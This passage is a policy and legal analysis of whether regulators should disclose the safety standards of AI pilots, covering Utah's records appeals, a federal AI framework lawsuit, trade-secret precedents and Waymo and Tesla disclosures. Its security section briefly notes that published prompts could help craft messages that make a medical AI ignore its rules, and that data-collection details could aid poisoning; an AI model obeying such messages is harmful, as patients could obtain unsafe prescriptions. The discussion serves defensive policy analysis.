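In practice, requesters also start late. The public heard about Doctronic's contract on 6 January, 74 days into its term. Someone who filed a request that day and followed the contested timetable would have received an order from the records director in late April. The order would still have been useful, because a physician was checking every renewal at the time. A court petition in late May would have left about five months before the first term ended.

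The date the company reaches the pass mark therefore matters as well as the date the pilot ends. A pass mark is most useful to outsiders before the company reaches it, while they can still argue that it is too low. A popular service might reach 250 prescriptions in only a few weeks, and even a fast response to a records request would then come too late.

### How the new records office has performed

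Until 2025, appeals went to the seven-member State Records Committee. On 6 March that year, the legislature voted to replace it with one lawyer whom the governor appoints and the Senate approves, as KUER's *Lawmakers give the green light to dissolve Utah's 7-member State Records Committee* (2025) reported. The bill's Senate sponsor, Mike McKell, called the old process "too slow and too inefficient".

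The new office has clearly been faster. Its director, Lonny Pehrson, gave lawmakers the figures for the first year in September 2026, and KSL's *Utah Government Records Office asks lawmakers for help to handle increasing appeals* reported them:

- Pehrson inherited 102 pending appeals, partly because the committee had been unable to meet for some time for lack of members.
- He held 170 hearings and decided 276 appeals. Another 79 ended because the requester withdrew or the parties resolved them in some other way.
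- The average wait for a hearing fell from 130 days to less than 64.
- Requesters and others filed 309 new appeals, which the office called "a drastic increase over past years".

The shorter wait significantly changes the timetable. With a 130-day wait, the hearing in the contested case would come on day 168, almost halfway through the pilot.

But the improvement may not last. The office closed 355 appeals and received 309, so the backlog should have fallen to 56. Most of the new appeals came late in the year, because the monthly number almost doubled in December and stayed high. If it had stayed at exactly double, the office would have been receiving about 33 appeals a month by the summer, or 390 a year, more than it closed in its first year.

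Pehrson attributed the rise partly to AI tools that help people prepare their arguments. He asked lawmakers to let him dismiss some appeals without a hearing and to make agencies file their arguments earlier. In his written report, he also warned that the office might eventually need more lawyers and longer deadlines, though he told KSL that he had no plans to request them soon. Longer deadlines would cancel some of the benefit of those changes for anyone requesting records about a short pilot.

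The figures KSL reported also do not separate orders to release records from orders to withhold them, or show how often a company's confidentiality claim succeeded. An office could clear its backlog quickly whether it mostly agreed with agencies or mostly ordered release.

The reform had critics from the start, and they were still unhappy after its first year, according to Gehrke (2026) in *Utah's new public records chief is deciding cases twice as fast*. The obvious concern is independence, because seven people with different backgrounds used to decide whether a state agency could keep a record secret, and now one person appointed by the governor does. Gehrke's newspaper, the Salt Lake Tribune, had reported in 2025 that Pehrson fought to keep the calendar of Sean Reyes, a former state attorney general, private. The concern applies fairly directly to AI pilots because the Office is also part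 of the governor's administration and the state has promoted the pilots heavily.

In support of the bill, ULCT's *SB277 one pager* (2025) answered that a lawyer who decided cases in a biased way could face professional discipline, and that the bill changed only who makes the decision. ULCT represents Utah's cities and towns, which have to answer records requests themselves, so it is not neutral. But its second point is mostly right about the enacted law, which kept the deadlines and the balancing test. Professional discipline seems like weak protection against a consistent but honest lean towards secrecy, because that would break no rule. Publishing the share of appeals that requesters win, with a separate figure for business claims, would do more to settle the argument.

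### The federal request for the frontier AI framework

A federal case shows what can happen when a well-resourced requester moves as quickly as possible. In June 2026, the president ordered agencies to create a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier AI models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, before their release. Only the companies involved can see the framework's rules, so outsiders face the same problem as in AI pilots like Utah's, though it is not itself such a pilot.

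Under the order, developers could give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to a new model. "Trusted partners" would then get access before everyone else. The order also led to GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate on cybersecurity weaknesses. In early August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the framework's details.

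Protect Democracy requested the records from four agencies on 7 August and sued on 1 September. According to its *Complaint* (2026), the group wanted the text of the framework, the terms for taking part, the participants' names, the criteria for access to models and the legal authority for both programmes. It did not request the classified benchmarks that determine which models the framework covers.

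The group asked for faster processing because the value of the records was "measured in weeks". Congress had to decide by 30 September whether to extend the legal protections that GOLD EAGLE relied on, and developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months. Each release could mean another decision under rules that the public had not seen. The same argument applies to a pilot that loosens supervision after 250 cases.

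None of the agencies had produced anything by the time of the lawsuit:

- The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The group appealed the next day, as its lawyer recounted in El-Mallawany (2026), in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*.
- The Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security did not respond to the request for faster processing within the 10 days the law allows.
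- The Office of Science and Technology Policy told the group to deliver its request by another route, which it did on 25 August.

Protect Democracy filed its *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) with the suit, asking the court to order faster processing. Two weeks later, the parties told the court that they had narrowed the records request to four categories, which The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes as an agreement. The framework was still secret in October, when Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) reported that Democrats were pressing the White House for it.

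The government's answer came on 30 October, 84 days after the request. It withheld all 30 records that it had found, 60 pages in total, and said it could not separate out anything for release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out what the accompanying index lists:

| Record | Length | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security, a cybersecurity statute, and internal or privileged communications |
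| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 pages | Internal or privileged communications |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 pages | National security, a cybersecurity statute, and confidential commercial information |

There are understandable reasons to withhold the emails. The government says it drew up the lists of trusted partners from confidential customer lists, and a hostile state might want to know which organisations have early access to a powerful model.

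Withholding the framework itself is harder to defend. The national security exemption covers only classified information, but a White House official described the framework to reporters in August as unclassified. The government may have classified it since. It will also have to explain how a finished document it reviewed with companies still counts as an internal communication. And it is surprising that no paragraph in seven pages of procedure would be safe to release.

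Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these arguments as of 6 November, and news outlets do not appear to have reported one since. The group has therefore received no pages after almost three months and a federal lawsuit. The original deadline for Congress had passed by the end of October.

The index was still useful because it disclosed the framework's title, date and length, and the exemptions the government relies on for each record. Outsiders had previously known only that an official had called the framework complete. A judge or a congressional committee can now ask for a specific seven-page document.

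Utah's law, GRAMA, compares well with this. It gives the requester a hearing within about two months of the second appeal, and the records director can release a protected record because the public needs it. Federal law doesn't give judges that general power over properly exempt records. A GRAMA request can still take longer than a pilot if the company goes to court, but by then the requester will at least have had a decision from someone outside the agency.

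Medicare's WISeR pilot is closer to the Utah programmes because it affects individual patients' care. Technology companies use their AI systems to help decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance. Under the plan Medicare announced in 2025, the pilot would run for six years from January 2026. A requester who wanted the companies' accuracy requirements would have to deal with Exemption 4, but even two years of litigation would leave most of the pilot still to run. In Utah, two years is twice the length of a typical first term.

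### Requests work best for documents people already know about

Doctronic's amended contract is a nearly ideal subject for a records request. A requester can describe it in one line, and because the first version is already online, the company would struggle to justify keeping the rule for ending a physician's review confidential.

Doctronic's unpublished thresholds for sending a patient to a physician are a harder case. Outsiders know the thresholds exist, but not whether the Office has a document containing them or they are only in the company's software. If the company never gave them to the state, the Office may have nothing to release.

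Requests are least useful for standards the public has never heard of. For example, the Office and a company might agree by email that three serious disagreements in a month would pause a pilot. No patient would think to ask for that email, and a broad request might miss it. In a related case, Protect Democracy asked for the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, but the federal index lists none. There may be no written terms, or the agencies may not have found them.

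One of Pehrson's proposals could make this worse. He wants to be able to dismiss an appeal without a hearing when an agency says that no record exists and the requester has not proved otherwise. This would save time on hopeless cases, but someone who suspects that an unpublished safety standard exists will rarely have proof, and a hearing may be the only chance to ask the agency how it searched.

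A requester can work around some of this by first asking for records that mention other records, such as the agenda of a meeting between the Office and the company or the cover email for a monthly report. A second request can then name the right document. But each request takes about two weeks if the Office cooperates and much longer if it doesn't, and the company keeps treating patients in the meantime under the standard the requester is trying to find.

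## Is a safety standard a trade secret?

Even after a requester finds the right document, the agency may withhold it as a trade secret. Proposals for AI pilots can contain real trade secrets, such as source code. But a safety standard consists largely of rules like "send pregnant patients to a doctor", which are much less likely to qualify. The difficult cases are mainly the exact settings that trigger a handover to a doctor and the tests a company uses to find its system's weaknesses.

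### What a company has to show

Utah's definition of a trade secret has three elements: the information is valuable because it is secret, others cannot easily find it out by proper means (which generally include using and studying a product), and its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A dosing guideline published in a medical journal does not qualify, however valuable it is, because it is already public. A company's holiday rota does not qualify either, even if it is kept secret, because it is worth nothing to a rival.

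New York courts use six factors from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. They appear in a decision by the New York Supreme Court, Albany County, *Matter of Rayner v New York State Dept. of Corr* (2023):

- how widely people outside the business know the information
- how widely employees and others involved in the business know it
- what the business does to guard it
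- how valuable it is to the business and its competitors
- how much effort or money the business spent on developing it
- how hard it would be for others to acquire or duplicate it properly

These factors do not bind anyone in Utah, but a company defending a claim there would probably bring much the same evidence.

Hattingh (2026) explains in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that companies can more easily claim secrecy for specific instructions than for general descriptions, because a rival can copy the specifics. A competitor can make a sauce from its recipe but not from the words "contains peanuts" on its label, which could save a customer's life. Much of a safety standard is like the label. Even specific details are not necessarily secrets worth protecting. A competitor who learns that a pilot requires 98% agreement still has to build a system that reaches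 it.

### Sorting the contents of a proposal

The table illustrates how the three elements might apply to nine things a proposal could contain, using Doctronic's published proposal as the example. A Utah court could classify the items differently, especially if the company presented evidence that no one outside the company has seen.

| Item | What Doctronic's published proposal contains | Trade-secret claim |
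|---|---|---|
| Source code | None | Strong |
| Prompts, the written instructions that steer a language model | None | Strong, unless they mostly repeat published guidelines |
| Training data | A statement that the system learned from established medical protocols | Strong for the datasets, weak for a general description |
| Test cases | None | Fairly strong for a full set, weaker for a single case |
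| Names of measures | Seven | Very weak |
| Pass marks | None | Weak |
| Escalation rules | General triggers, without thresholds | Weak for the triggers, unsettled for the exact thresholds |
| Exclusions | Controlled substances, and any drug missing from the formulary | Weak |
| Incident counts | None, because the pilot had not started | Weak |

The proposal already shows how a company can describe its technology without revealing how to copy it. In Schedule B of the contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy disclosed that Doctronic uses several AI agents and that a language model automatically reviews patients' conversations with the system. A competitor could have guessed both facts. The document does not include the reviewing model's instructions, which might have taken months to get right.

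**Escalation rules** are harder to classify because the term covers two different kinds of rule. Suppose the system sends a patient to a doctor when a kidney test falls below the level on a drug's official label. Anyone can read the label, so the rule is not secret. Suppose instead that Doctronic compared thousands of cases and found that the system makes more mistakes when its internal confidence score is below 0.83. That number took work to find, and a rival could not look it up. It would also be nearly useless to a patient, who never sees the score.

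Doctronic probably uses a lot of the first kind. In its proposal, the company promises that the system will apply "evidence-based clinical guidelines" and ask the questions a licensed physician would ask. It would struggle to claim that its rules are secret after presenting them as standard medical practice to win approval.

The claim that pass marks are trade secrets has two weaknesses. Pass marks do not help anyone build the system, and the Office must approve them, so they are partly the state's decision about what is safe enough. The company's best argument is that a low pass mark could reveal how badly it expects its system to perform, which rivals could use to win sales, but customers would want that information too.

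**Exclusions** are easy to discover because anyone who asks for an excluded drug learns that it is excluded. Doctronic also publishes a list of the medicines it will renew, on its website, so it is not making a reasonable effort to keep the exclusions secret.

Test cases have a better claim to being trade secrets. Doctors need a long time to write a few hundred realistic patient cases with the correct response to each, and a competitor that obtained them could immediately run them on its own system. But disclosing a single case, such as one about a patient who mentions a pregnancy, would reveal very little.

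Incident counts can hurt a company, but mostly by putting off customers. A rival cannot use the fact that four patients complained of side effects to build a product. The Office has already published the risk ratings of the incidents reported in Doctronic's pilot, as the law firm Hooper Lundy noted, so at least the ratings are no longer secret.

A company that loses the trade-secret argument can still try GRAMA's longer test for other commercial information.

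### A court that protected the thresholds

*Rayner* is the best precedent for a company that wants to keep its thresholds secret. Martha Rayner, a law professor at Fordham University, wanted to know how New York's parole board assessed people in prison. The board uses COMPAS, a program that turns questionnaire answers into scores for risks such as committing a violent felony. COMPAS sorts each score into one of ten groups, based on the results of a comparison population, and labels the groups low, medium or high risk. The scores at the boundaries between the groups are called cut-points.

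In January 2022, Rayner asked the state corrections department for:

- the formulas for the risk and needs scores
- the cut-points
- the rules for labelling the ten groups low, medium or high
- the data on the comparison population
- all studies validating New York's version of the program

The department refused the whole request in June and rejected an appeal in July. Rayner sued in November. Equivant, the company that makes COMPAS, joined the case, and the head of its research team gave evidence about what the program had cost to develop and how the company restricted access to it. Judge Richard Platkin read 326 pages of records in private. In September 2023, 20 months after the request, he dismissed the case without ordering the release of any of them.

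Rayner mainly argued that equivant had no competition to fear. New York was the only customer for this version of COMPAS, and equivant had not faced a competitive bid there since the 1990s. Platkin answered that a competitor with the formulas and cut-points could offer the state the same product for much less, because it would not have to repeat the research. He also rejected an argument based on similar details that equivant and public agencies had published about other versions, because those details did not disclose how New York's version worked.

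That last point matters for Utah. Legion's published pass mark does not prove that another company's pass mark is public knowledge.

Doctronic's unpublished thresholds resemble the COMPAS cut-points, because both are part of how software turns a person's answers into a decision. But if the parole board had required COMPAS to be right 90% of the time, knowing that pass mark would not have helped a rival build the software. *Rayner* therefore supports a company's claim to secrecy much more strongly for its escalation thresholds than for its pass marks.

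The decision also has limits. It came from the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial-level court despite its name. The opinion does not separately discuss the validation studies, so it offers little guidance on whether evidence of a system's accuracy can be a trade secret. Platkin also wrote that any exception for the public interest in parole would have to come from the legislature. Utah's legislature has already provided a public-interest exception in GRAMA's balancing test, which can allow disclosure of even a trade secret.

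Outsiders have tested COMPAS without seeing its formulas. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, describes a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into an earlier COMPAS tool, a widely used program for predicting reoffending. By comparing scores with later arrests, the reporters found that the tool wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. The public may likewise learn more from an AI pilot's results than from its code.

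### Would competitors copy it?

Platkin's worry about cheap imitation is a serious one in AI. According to Musser, AI companies often have no legal protection except trade secrecy. Copyright does not seem to cover a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because no human wrote them, and patents cover only some inventions. Much of the progress comes from better data and know-how, which a company can protect only by keeping them secret. Competitors can also train a cheaper model to imitate a company's model using only its answers, so the company has good reason not to give away anything more.

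Competitors could also copy safety work. A rival could start from Doctronic's formulary, for example, and skip part of the work clinicians did to remove risky drugs.

But if a rival copies a good list of exclusions, the rival's patients are safer. Copying could discourage companies from doing expensive safety research, but it is less likely to discourage them from developing the basic safeguards, because they need those to get permission for the pilot.

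The copying argument is therefore strong for code, prompts and full sets of test cases, but weak for most of the conditions they must meet. Musser points out that regulators can set numerical performance standards without making companies disclose how their systems work. This is a good reason to publish pass marks, because people who can see a system's required result and its actual result have less need to see inside it.

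### Would companies stay away or tell regulators less?

A company can avoid disclosure by not applying for a pilot, or by applying somewhere that discloses less. This was the fear behind Florida's 2023 sandbox bill. A company could also join but become careful about what it writes down, which might be worse. If an engineer suspects that the system misreads some pill-bottle labels, the Office would want to hear about it long before there is any proof. But the engineer may not send an email about it if they expect the email to appear in a newspaper.

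There is limited evidence on whether publishing proposals deters companies. Utah published Doctronic's contract and full proposal in January 2026, and companies kept applying. The state later told its medical board that it had about 40 new proposals to evaluate, and it announced three more pilots in October. The state's older general sandbox kept its applications closed and had attracted only two applicants by early 2022. The two programmes differ too much for a fair comparison, and nobody knows how many companies would have applied to the AI programme if it had been more secretive.

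Pesticides offer an older example. In 1978, Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to disclose much of the safety data that manufacturers submitted. The U.S. Supreme Court later observed that the chemical company Monsanto nevertheless kept expanding its research and submitting data. But Monsanto had to register its pesticides to sell them in the United States, whereas an AI company that dislikes Utah's terms can try Arizona or Texas.

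The worry about frankness is less convincing for information that a company must report. The contract requires Doctronic to report any complaint it receives and any adverse outcome it becomes aware of. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the Office can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement ends if the plan is inadequate. The Office can also end the agreement at any time for any reason, so a company that hid a serious incident would risk the whole pilot.

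No contract can make an engineer share a hunch, though, so it makes sense to protect early discussions and tentative analyses. That reasoning does not apply to a count of confirmed incidents or to the pass mark.

### Would patients game the rules?

Publishing the rules for when an AI system hands a patient over to a doctor could make some of its checks less reliable. A patient who has run out of blood-pressure tablets may want the prescription more than a conversation with a doctor, and might not mention dizziness if the rules list it as a trigger for handover. The system has to rely on the patient's answers because it cannot see the patient sway on the way into the room. Someone who wants a drug for the wrong reasons would study the rules even more closely.

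This is plausible, but secrecy would probably not prevent much of it. The system has to ask about side effects, and a patient can guess that answering "yes" may cause a delay. Patients can also lie to doctors or try again with different answers. Most presumably do not want their medicine to harm them, and a clear explanation of why dizziness matters might make some more honest. Doctronic also excludes controlled substances, the drugs people have the most reason to lie for.

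Checks that do not depend on the patient's word are a better defence. Doctronic's identity check, for instance, is partly meant to stop people from using several accounts to get extra refills. The company could reasonably keep the details of any fraud detection private while publishing the medical reasons for a handover.

The company can game a pass mark, which it already knows, but patients cannot, because they do not control how often physicians agree with the system. Suppose a system recommends renewal for 72 of 100 requests and physicians disagree with six of those recommendations, so the agreement rate is about 92%. The company then makes the system send ten difficult cases from those 72 to a doctor instead, including five of the six that physicians disagreed with. Physicians now agree with 61 of the remaining 62 recommendations, which is above 98%. This may be good for safety, but the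 system has not become any better at judging difficult cases. Readers could spot the change if the company published its escalation rate next to the pass mark and the result.

### Would attackers benefit?

Security is the best reason to withhold certain details. If testers find that an edited photo of a pill bottle fools Doctronic's image check, publishing the photo would give anyone a way to get a prescription. Publishing a system's prompts might help someone write a message that makes the system ignore its rules. Musser adds that even a fairly general account of how a company collects its training data can help attackers plant misleading material where the company will find it.

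Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding a system's design can make an attack harder, because the attacker must first work out how the system functions, but they consider it risky to rely on this. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military code should stay secure even if the enemy captured the system. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, later stated the same principle as "The enemy knows the system being used".

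There are practical reasons for this advice:

- A flaw exists whether or not anybody publishes it, and an attacker may find it independently.
- Outside researchers find problems that a company's own staff miss.
- Other designers can learn from the mistake and avoid repeating it.

Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that publishing code helps only if people study it and the developers fix the bugs promptly. They also don't think companies must publish every detail. Under coordinated disclosure, now a common practice, a researcher tells the company about a flaw privately and publishes it after the company has had time to fix it.

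That approach would suit the edited photo if Doctronic can fix the image check. Some weaknesses in language models are harder to fix than ordinary software bugs, so the wait could outlast a 12-month pilot. The Office would have to decide whether to warn pharmacists about the weakness without explaining how to exploit it. Warning them seems better than saying nothing while patients are still using the system.

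Very little of this applies to a pass mark, a list of excluded drugs or a count of incidents. For example, an attacker could not work out how to change a decision just from knowing that physicians must agree with 98% of them.

### When releasing a secret means paying for it

If the Office releases a genuine trade secret, the company could argue that the state has taken its property. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court applied this rule to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which arose from Monsanto's challenge to the 1978 pesticide law.

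Monsanto had submitted health, safety and environmental data to the EPA to register its pesticides. The new law let the agency disclose much of the data and, after a waiting period, use it to evaluate competitors' products. The Court held that the data were property to the extent that state law recognised them as trade secrets. Whether disclosure was a taking depended largely on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data.

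| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the pesticide law provided | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about disclosure | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Confidentiality for trade secrets that the company had marked as such | Yes, if disclosure broke that promise and the company did not get adequate compensation |
| From 1 October 1978 | Notice that the EPA could disclose much of the safety data | No |

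Justice Sandra Day O'Connor would have treated public disclosure of the oldest data as a taking too. But under the Court's reasoning, a company has a weak case if it hands over information after the law has specified what the government may publish. Monsanto objected that the law forced it to give up property to get a registration. The Court replied that Monsanto had submitted the data voluntarily in exchange for the right to sell its products, in an industry the government had long regulated.

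The Court also said that a trade secret is valuable because it gives its owner an advantage over competitors who do not have it. On that reasoning, a company that loses customers because they learn its error rate has not lost a trade secret, since its competitors still do not know how to build its system.

Doctronic's contract shares features with both of the later periods. The Office promised to classify the application as a protected record, which resembles the guarantee Monsanto had between 1972 and 1978. But in the same clause the Office warned that some records may become public, and GRAMA already allowed the release of protected records in the public interest. Doctronic also applied voluntarily, in exchange for relief from rules that everyone else has to follow. A takings claim would probably fail for most of the application. It would be most likely to succeed for a genuine trade secret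 that Doctronic had identified when it applied.

Even a successful claim over a pass mark might bring little compensation. Compensation covers the market value that the owner loses, and it seems very unlikely that anyone would pay Legion for its pass mark of 98.

The Office could reduce the risk in future pilots by telling applicants, before they submit anything, what it intends to publish. Musser recommends this, although he notes that legal scholars disagree about whether a government can require companies to give up their secrets in return for a licence. He also suggests arbitration for companies that want compensation, because a law that offers it is less likely to fail in court.

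The main warning for regulators is *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies disclose their formulas. The law gave the companies no way to claim compensation. Musser describes the case as the only one in which a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets. The two judges in the majority agreed on the result but not the reason. One thought that publishing a trade secret always destroys the property completely, while the other weighed the law's effects.

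### xAI's challenge in California

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, is now using these rules to challenge a California law, AB 2013. The law requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, whether they contain copyrighted or personal information, and when the developer collected them. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, covers models released since 2022 and has no exception for trade secrets.

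xAI sued on 29 December 2025. It argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", in words reported by Bloomberg Law in *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In a later motion, it said the law "hands competitors a roadmap", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. The company published a short summary of its data the day after it sued, which it said revealed no trade secrets, but argued that full compliance would.

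On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that xAI had to identify its secrets precisely enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field. The company argued that differences between companies' datasets matter commercially, but did not allege that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) reports that the judge accepted that datasets and details about them could in theory be trade secrets, but criticised xAI's "generalized, abstract" approach.

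Hattingh wrote before the ruling and had expected this difficulty. If xAI had invented a better way to filter data, it could disclose that it filters its data without explaining the method. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries under the law, and Hattingh thought it would be highly unusual for information at that level of detail to be a trade secret.

xAI appealed. The federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The appeal is about whether to block the law for now, so the court could rule without deciding whether any particular dataset is a trade secret.

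A company in a Utah pilot would probably have a weaker takings claim than xAI. California's law covers any developer that offers generative AI to the state's residents, and it applies even to models released before the law existed. Hattingh considers this retroactivity a real difficulty for California, since a company can't decide to stay out of a market it entered in 2022. A pilot company can read the rules before joining and decide whether the relief is worth the disclosure.

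xAI also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that this could succeed. That argument would matter if Utah required companies to post their own safety results. It has much less force when the Office releases a document from its own files, because the company does not have to say anything.

### What courts have yet to settle

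Companies have a strong trade secret claim to their source code, training datasets and most of their prompts, but a weak one to the names of measures, pass marks, exclusions and incident counts. Their claim to full sets of test cases and the exact thresholds for calling a doctor is uncertain, though *Rayner* gives them a respectable argument for the thresholds.

Ownership is also unclear when a company and a regulator work out a standard together. If Doctronic proposed calling a doctor after three renewals and the Office insisted on two, the final number would have come from the state, and it would be strange for the company to claim it as a secret. But the company could argue that the number reveals something about how its system works.

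The xAI ruling suggests that a records official could test such a claim by asking what exactly is secret and what a competitor could do with it. Doctronic might have a good answer for the confidence score of 0.83, but it would struggle to find one for a rule that sends patients with signs of bleeding to a doctor.

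## What happened when driverless-car companies withheld their safety plans?

A company that wants to run driverless taxis gives its regulator much the same information as one that wants to renew prescriptions with AI: what the system can do, where it must not operate and what happens when something goes wrong. Disputes over who may read those files go back to at least 2021, three years before Utah set up its AI office. The companies have mostly managed to keep the files private, though in the best-known case nobody argued for disclosure.

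### Waymo's permit application

In early 2021, Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, applied to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for a permit to deploy its cars on public streets. No company may deploy such cars in the state until the DMV approves its application, according to Kennedy in a University of Richmond law journal. Waymo marked its application and its answers to the DMV's follow-up questions as confidential. The DMV issued the permit later that year.

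In October 2021, the DMV told Waymo that somebody had asked for the application under California's public-records law. The Next Web (2022) describes the requester as anonymous. Kennedy, GovTech and the court filing quoted in *Waymo sues California DMV over sensitive self-driving safety information* (2022) give an idea of what Waymo wanted to withhold:

- how the car recognises and gets through certain driving conditions
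- how the company would handle emergencies
- what it would do if a robotaxi started driving somewhere it was not supposed to go
- what limits the car had in San Francisco's tunnels, tight curves and steep hills
- descriptions of crashes, and the company's process for working out what caused them and fixing it

Several of these are safety standards like those in Utah's pilots. For example, a limit on steep hills is an exclusion. Waymo had a stronger case for withholding its process for analysing crashes, which it said had taken years of effort and experience to develop.

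According to the ruling in *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (Sacramento County Superior Court, 2022), Waymo gave the DMV a redacted copy of the application, and the requester challenged some of the redactions. On 20 January 2022, Waymo agreed to release part of the disputed text but not the rest. The DMV maintained that it would have to release everything unredacted unless Waymo got a court order, and Waymo sued on 21 January.

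So Waymo had to go to court to keep the record closed, whereas in Utah a contested record normally stays closed during appeals. Although that seems better for requesters, the judge heard arguments only from Waymo, because the DMV told the court that it did not oppose an order blocking the release and the requester never appeared.

### What the court decided

Judge Shelleyanne Chang issued a temporary order on 31 January and granted a preliminary injunction on 22 February, about four months after the DMV first told Waymo of the request. The injunction kept the documents closed while the case continued. The judge had to consider how likely Waymo was to win and which side would suffer more in the meantime.

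On the first point, California lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it unless secrecy would "tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice". Waymo had filed detailed statements explaining its redactions, and the court had no evidence of fraud or injustice. The court rated Waymo's chances as "very high". On the second, Waymo said competitors would learn how its cars worked, and nobody had told the court of any urgent need for the information.

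Both findings depend heavily on the absence of opposing arguments. A passenger or a fire department could have argued that hiding an emergency plan from people who might need it was unjust, and that the matter was urgent because the cars were already on the street. Waymo could have pointed out that trained drivers were still supervising its San Francisco robotaxis at the time. But the court never had to weigh these arguments. Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022) also treats the requester's absence as a key factor in the outcome.

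The ruling only stopped the DMV from releasing these particular documents in unredacted form for the time being. It is a four-page trial court ruling that does not go through the redactions one by one, so it did not establish that a limit on steep hills is a trade secret. The DMV's file on a different Waymo application, for driverless testing, is public. In it, Waymo describes keeping its driverless cars within a defined area where it had already tested them extensively.

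O'Hagan Meyer's *Superior Court Decision Provides Roadmap for Protecting Trade Secret Information* (2022), a law firm's commentary, presents Waymo's case as a model for anyone who gives trade secrets to a state agency. Waymo marked the documents as confidential when it filed them, offered a redacted version, dropped some redactions when challenged, and sued before the agency could release the rest. Other companies could easily follow the same steps.

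### What California puts in public now

A robotaxi service in California needs approval from two agencies. The DMV approves the vehicle and the conditions it may drive in, which engineers call its operational design domain. The California Public Utilities Commission approves the passenger service, including a passenger safety plan that explains how the company will protect riders when there is no driver.

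The commission's part of the process is fairly open. In January, Waymo asked the commission to approve an updated plan because the DMV had let it expand into more of the state (Waymo, *Advice Letter 0004*, 2026). The commission approved the plan in August, along with a new vehicle called the Ojai, after Waymo filed a supplement (California Public Utilities Commission, 2026). The commission posts these letters on its website, so anyone can see, without filing a records request, when the service area grew and which version of the plan applies.

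The DMV's application file contains more of the technical detail, but in 2021 getting even a redacted copy required a records request. A passenger in California can therefore follow the safety plan's approval quite easily, but may struggle to find out how the car decides a road is too steep.

### Which parts of a crash report can a company hide?

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes under its Standing General Order. The order covers automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions, and driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human stays responsible. A crash counts if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended.

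NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, reduced what companies have to report. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain the changes:

| Event | Earlier rule | Current rule |
|---|---|---|
| A death, hospital treatment, or a crash involving a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within one day and update within ten | Report within five days; a pedestrian or cyclist counts only if a vehicle hit them |
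| An air bag goes off | Report within five days | No change |
| A vehicle needs towing | Report within five days | Report within five days, but only for automated driving systems |
| A less serious crash with an automated driving system | Report every crash | Report monthly if property damage should exceed $1,000, or if there is less damage but the system's vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
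| A month with nothing to report | Confirm that there was nothing | No report |

The reports lost are mainly of crashes in which another driver hits a driverless car and does little damage. Losing these reports is reasonable. NHTSA also found that it often took several days to follow up on one-day reports anyway. It still expects about 5,400 reports a year of crashes involving automated driving systems and 3,700 of crashes involving driver assistance.

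Companies can claim confidentiality for only three fields: the version of the system, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative of what happened. NHTSA tells companies in the order that it intends to publish everything else and gives them no assurance of privacy. It cites *Argus Leader*, the Supreme Court decision that made such assurances relevant to Exemption 4. This notice makes it hard for a company to argue later that it expected other information, such as the date of a crash, to stay secret.

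The rules for the narrative are stricter than for the other two fields. The company must put brackets around the specific words it considers confidential, and the public version replaces only those words. Without the brackets, the claim is invalid. The company must also send NHTSA's lawyers a separate request with reasons.

### Tesla's blank narratives

On paper, this system is close to ideal for separating secrets from safety information, but until May 2026 Tesla withheld the whole narrative of every crash it reported under the order for its automated driving system. Electrek counted 17 such reports, while Torque News' *Tesla's 18 ADS crash reports all contain same 47 words* counted 18. Waymo's narratives were detailed, and Electrek found that Tesla was the only operator to redact its narratives completely.

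Seventeen reports are about 0.3% of the number NHTSA expects in a year, so an industry-wide average would make redaction look trivial, even though the public could not read any account of a Tesla robotaxi crash. The count also excludes any company that redacted only a few phrases.

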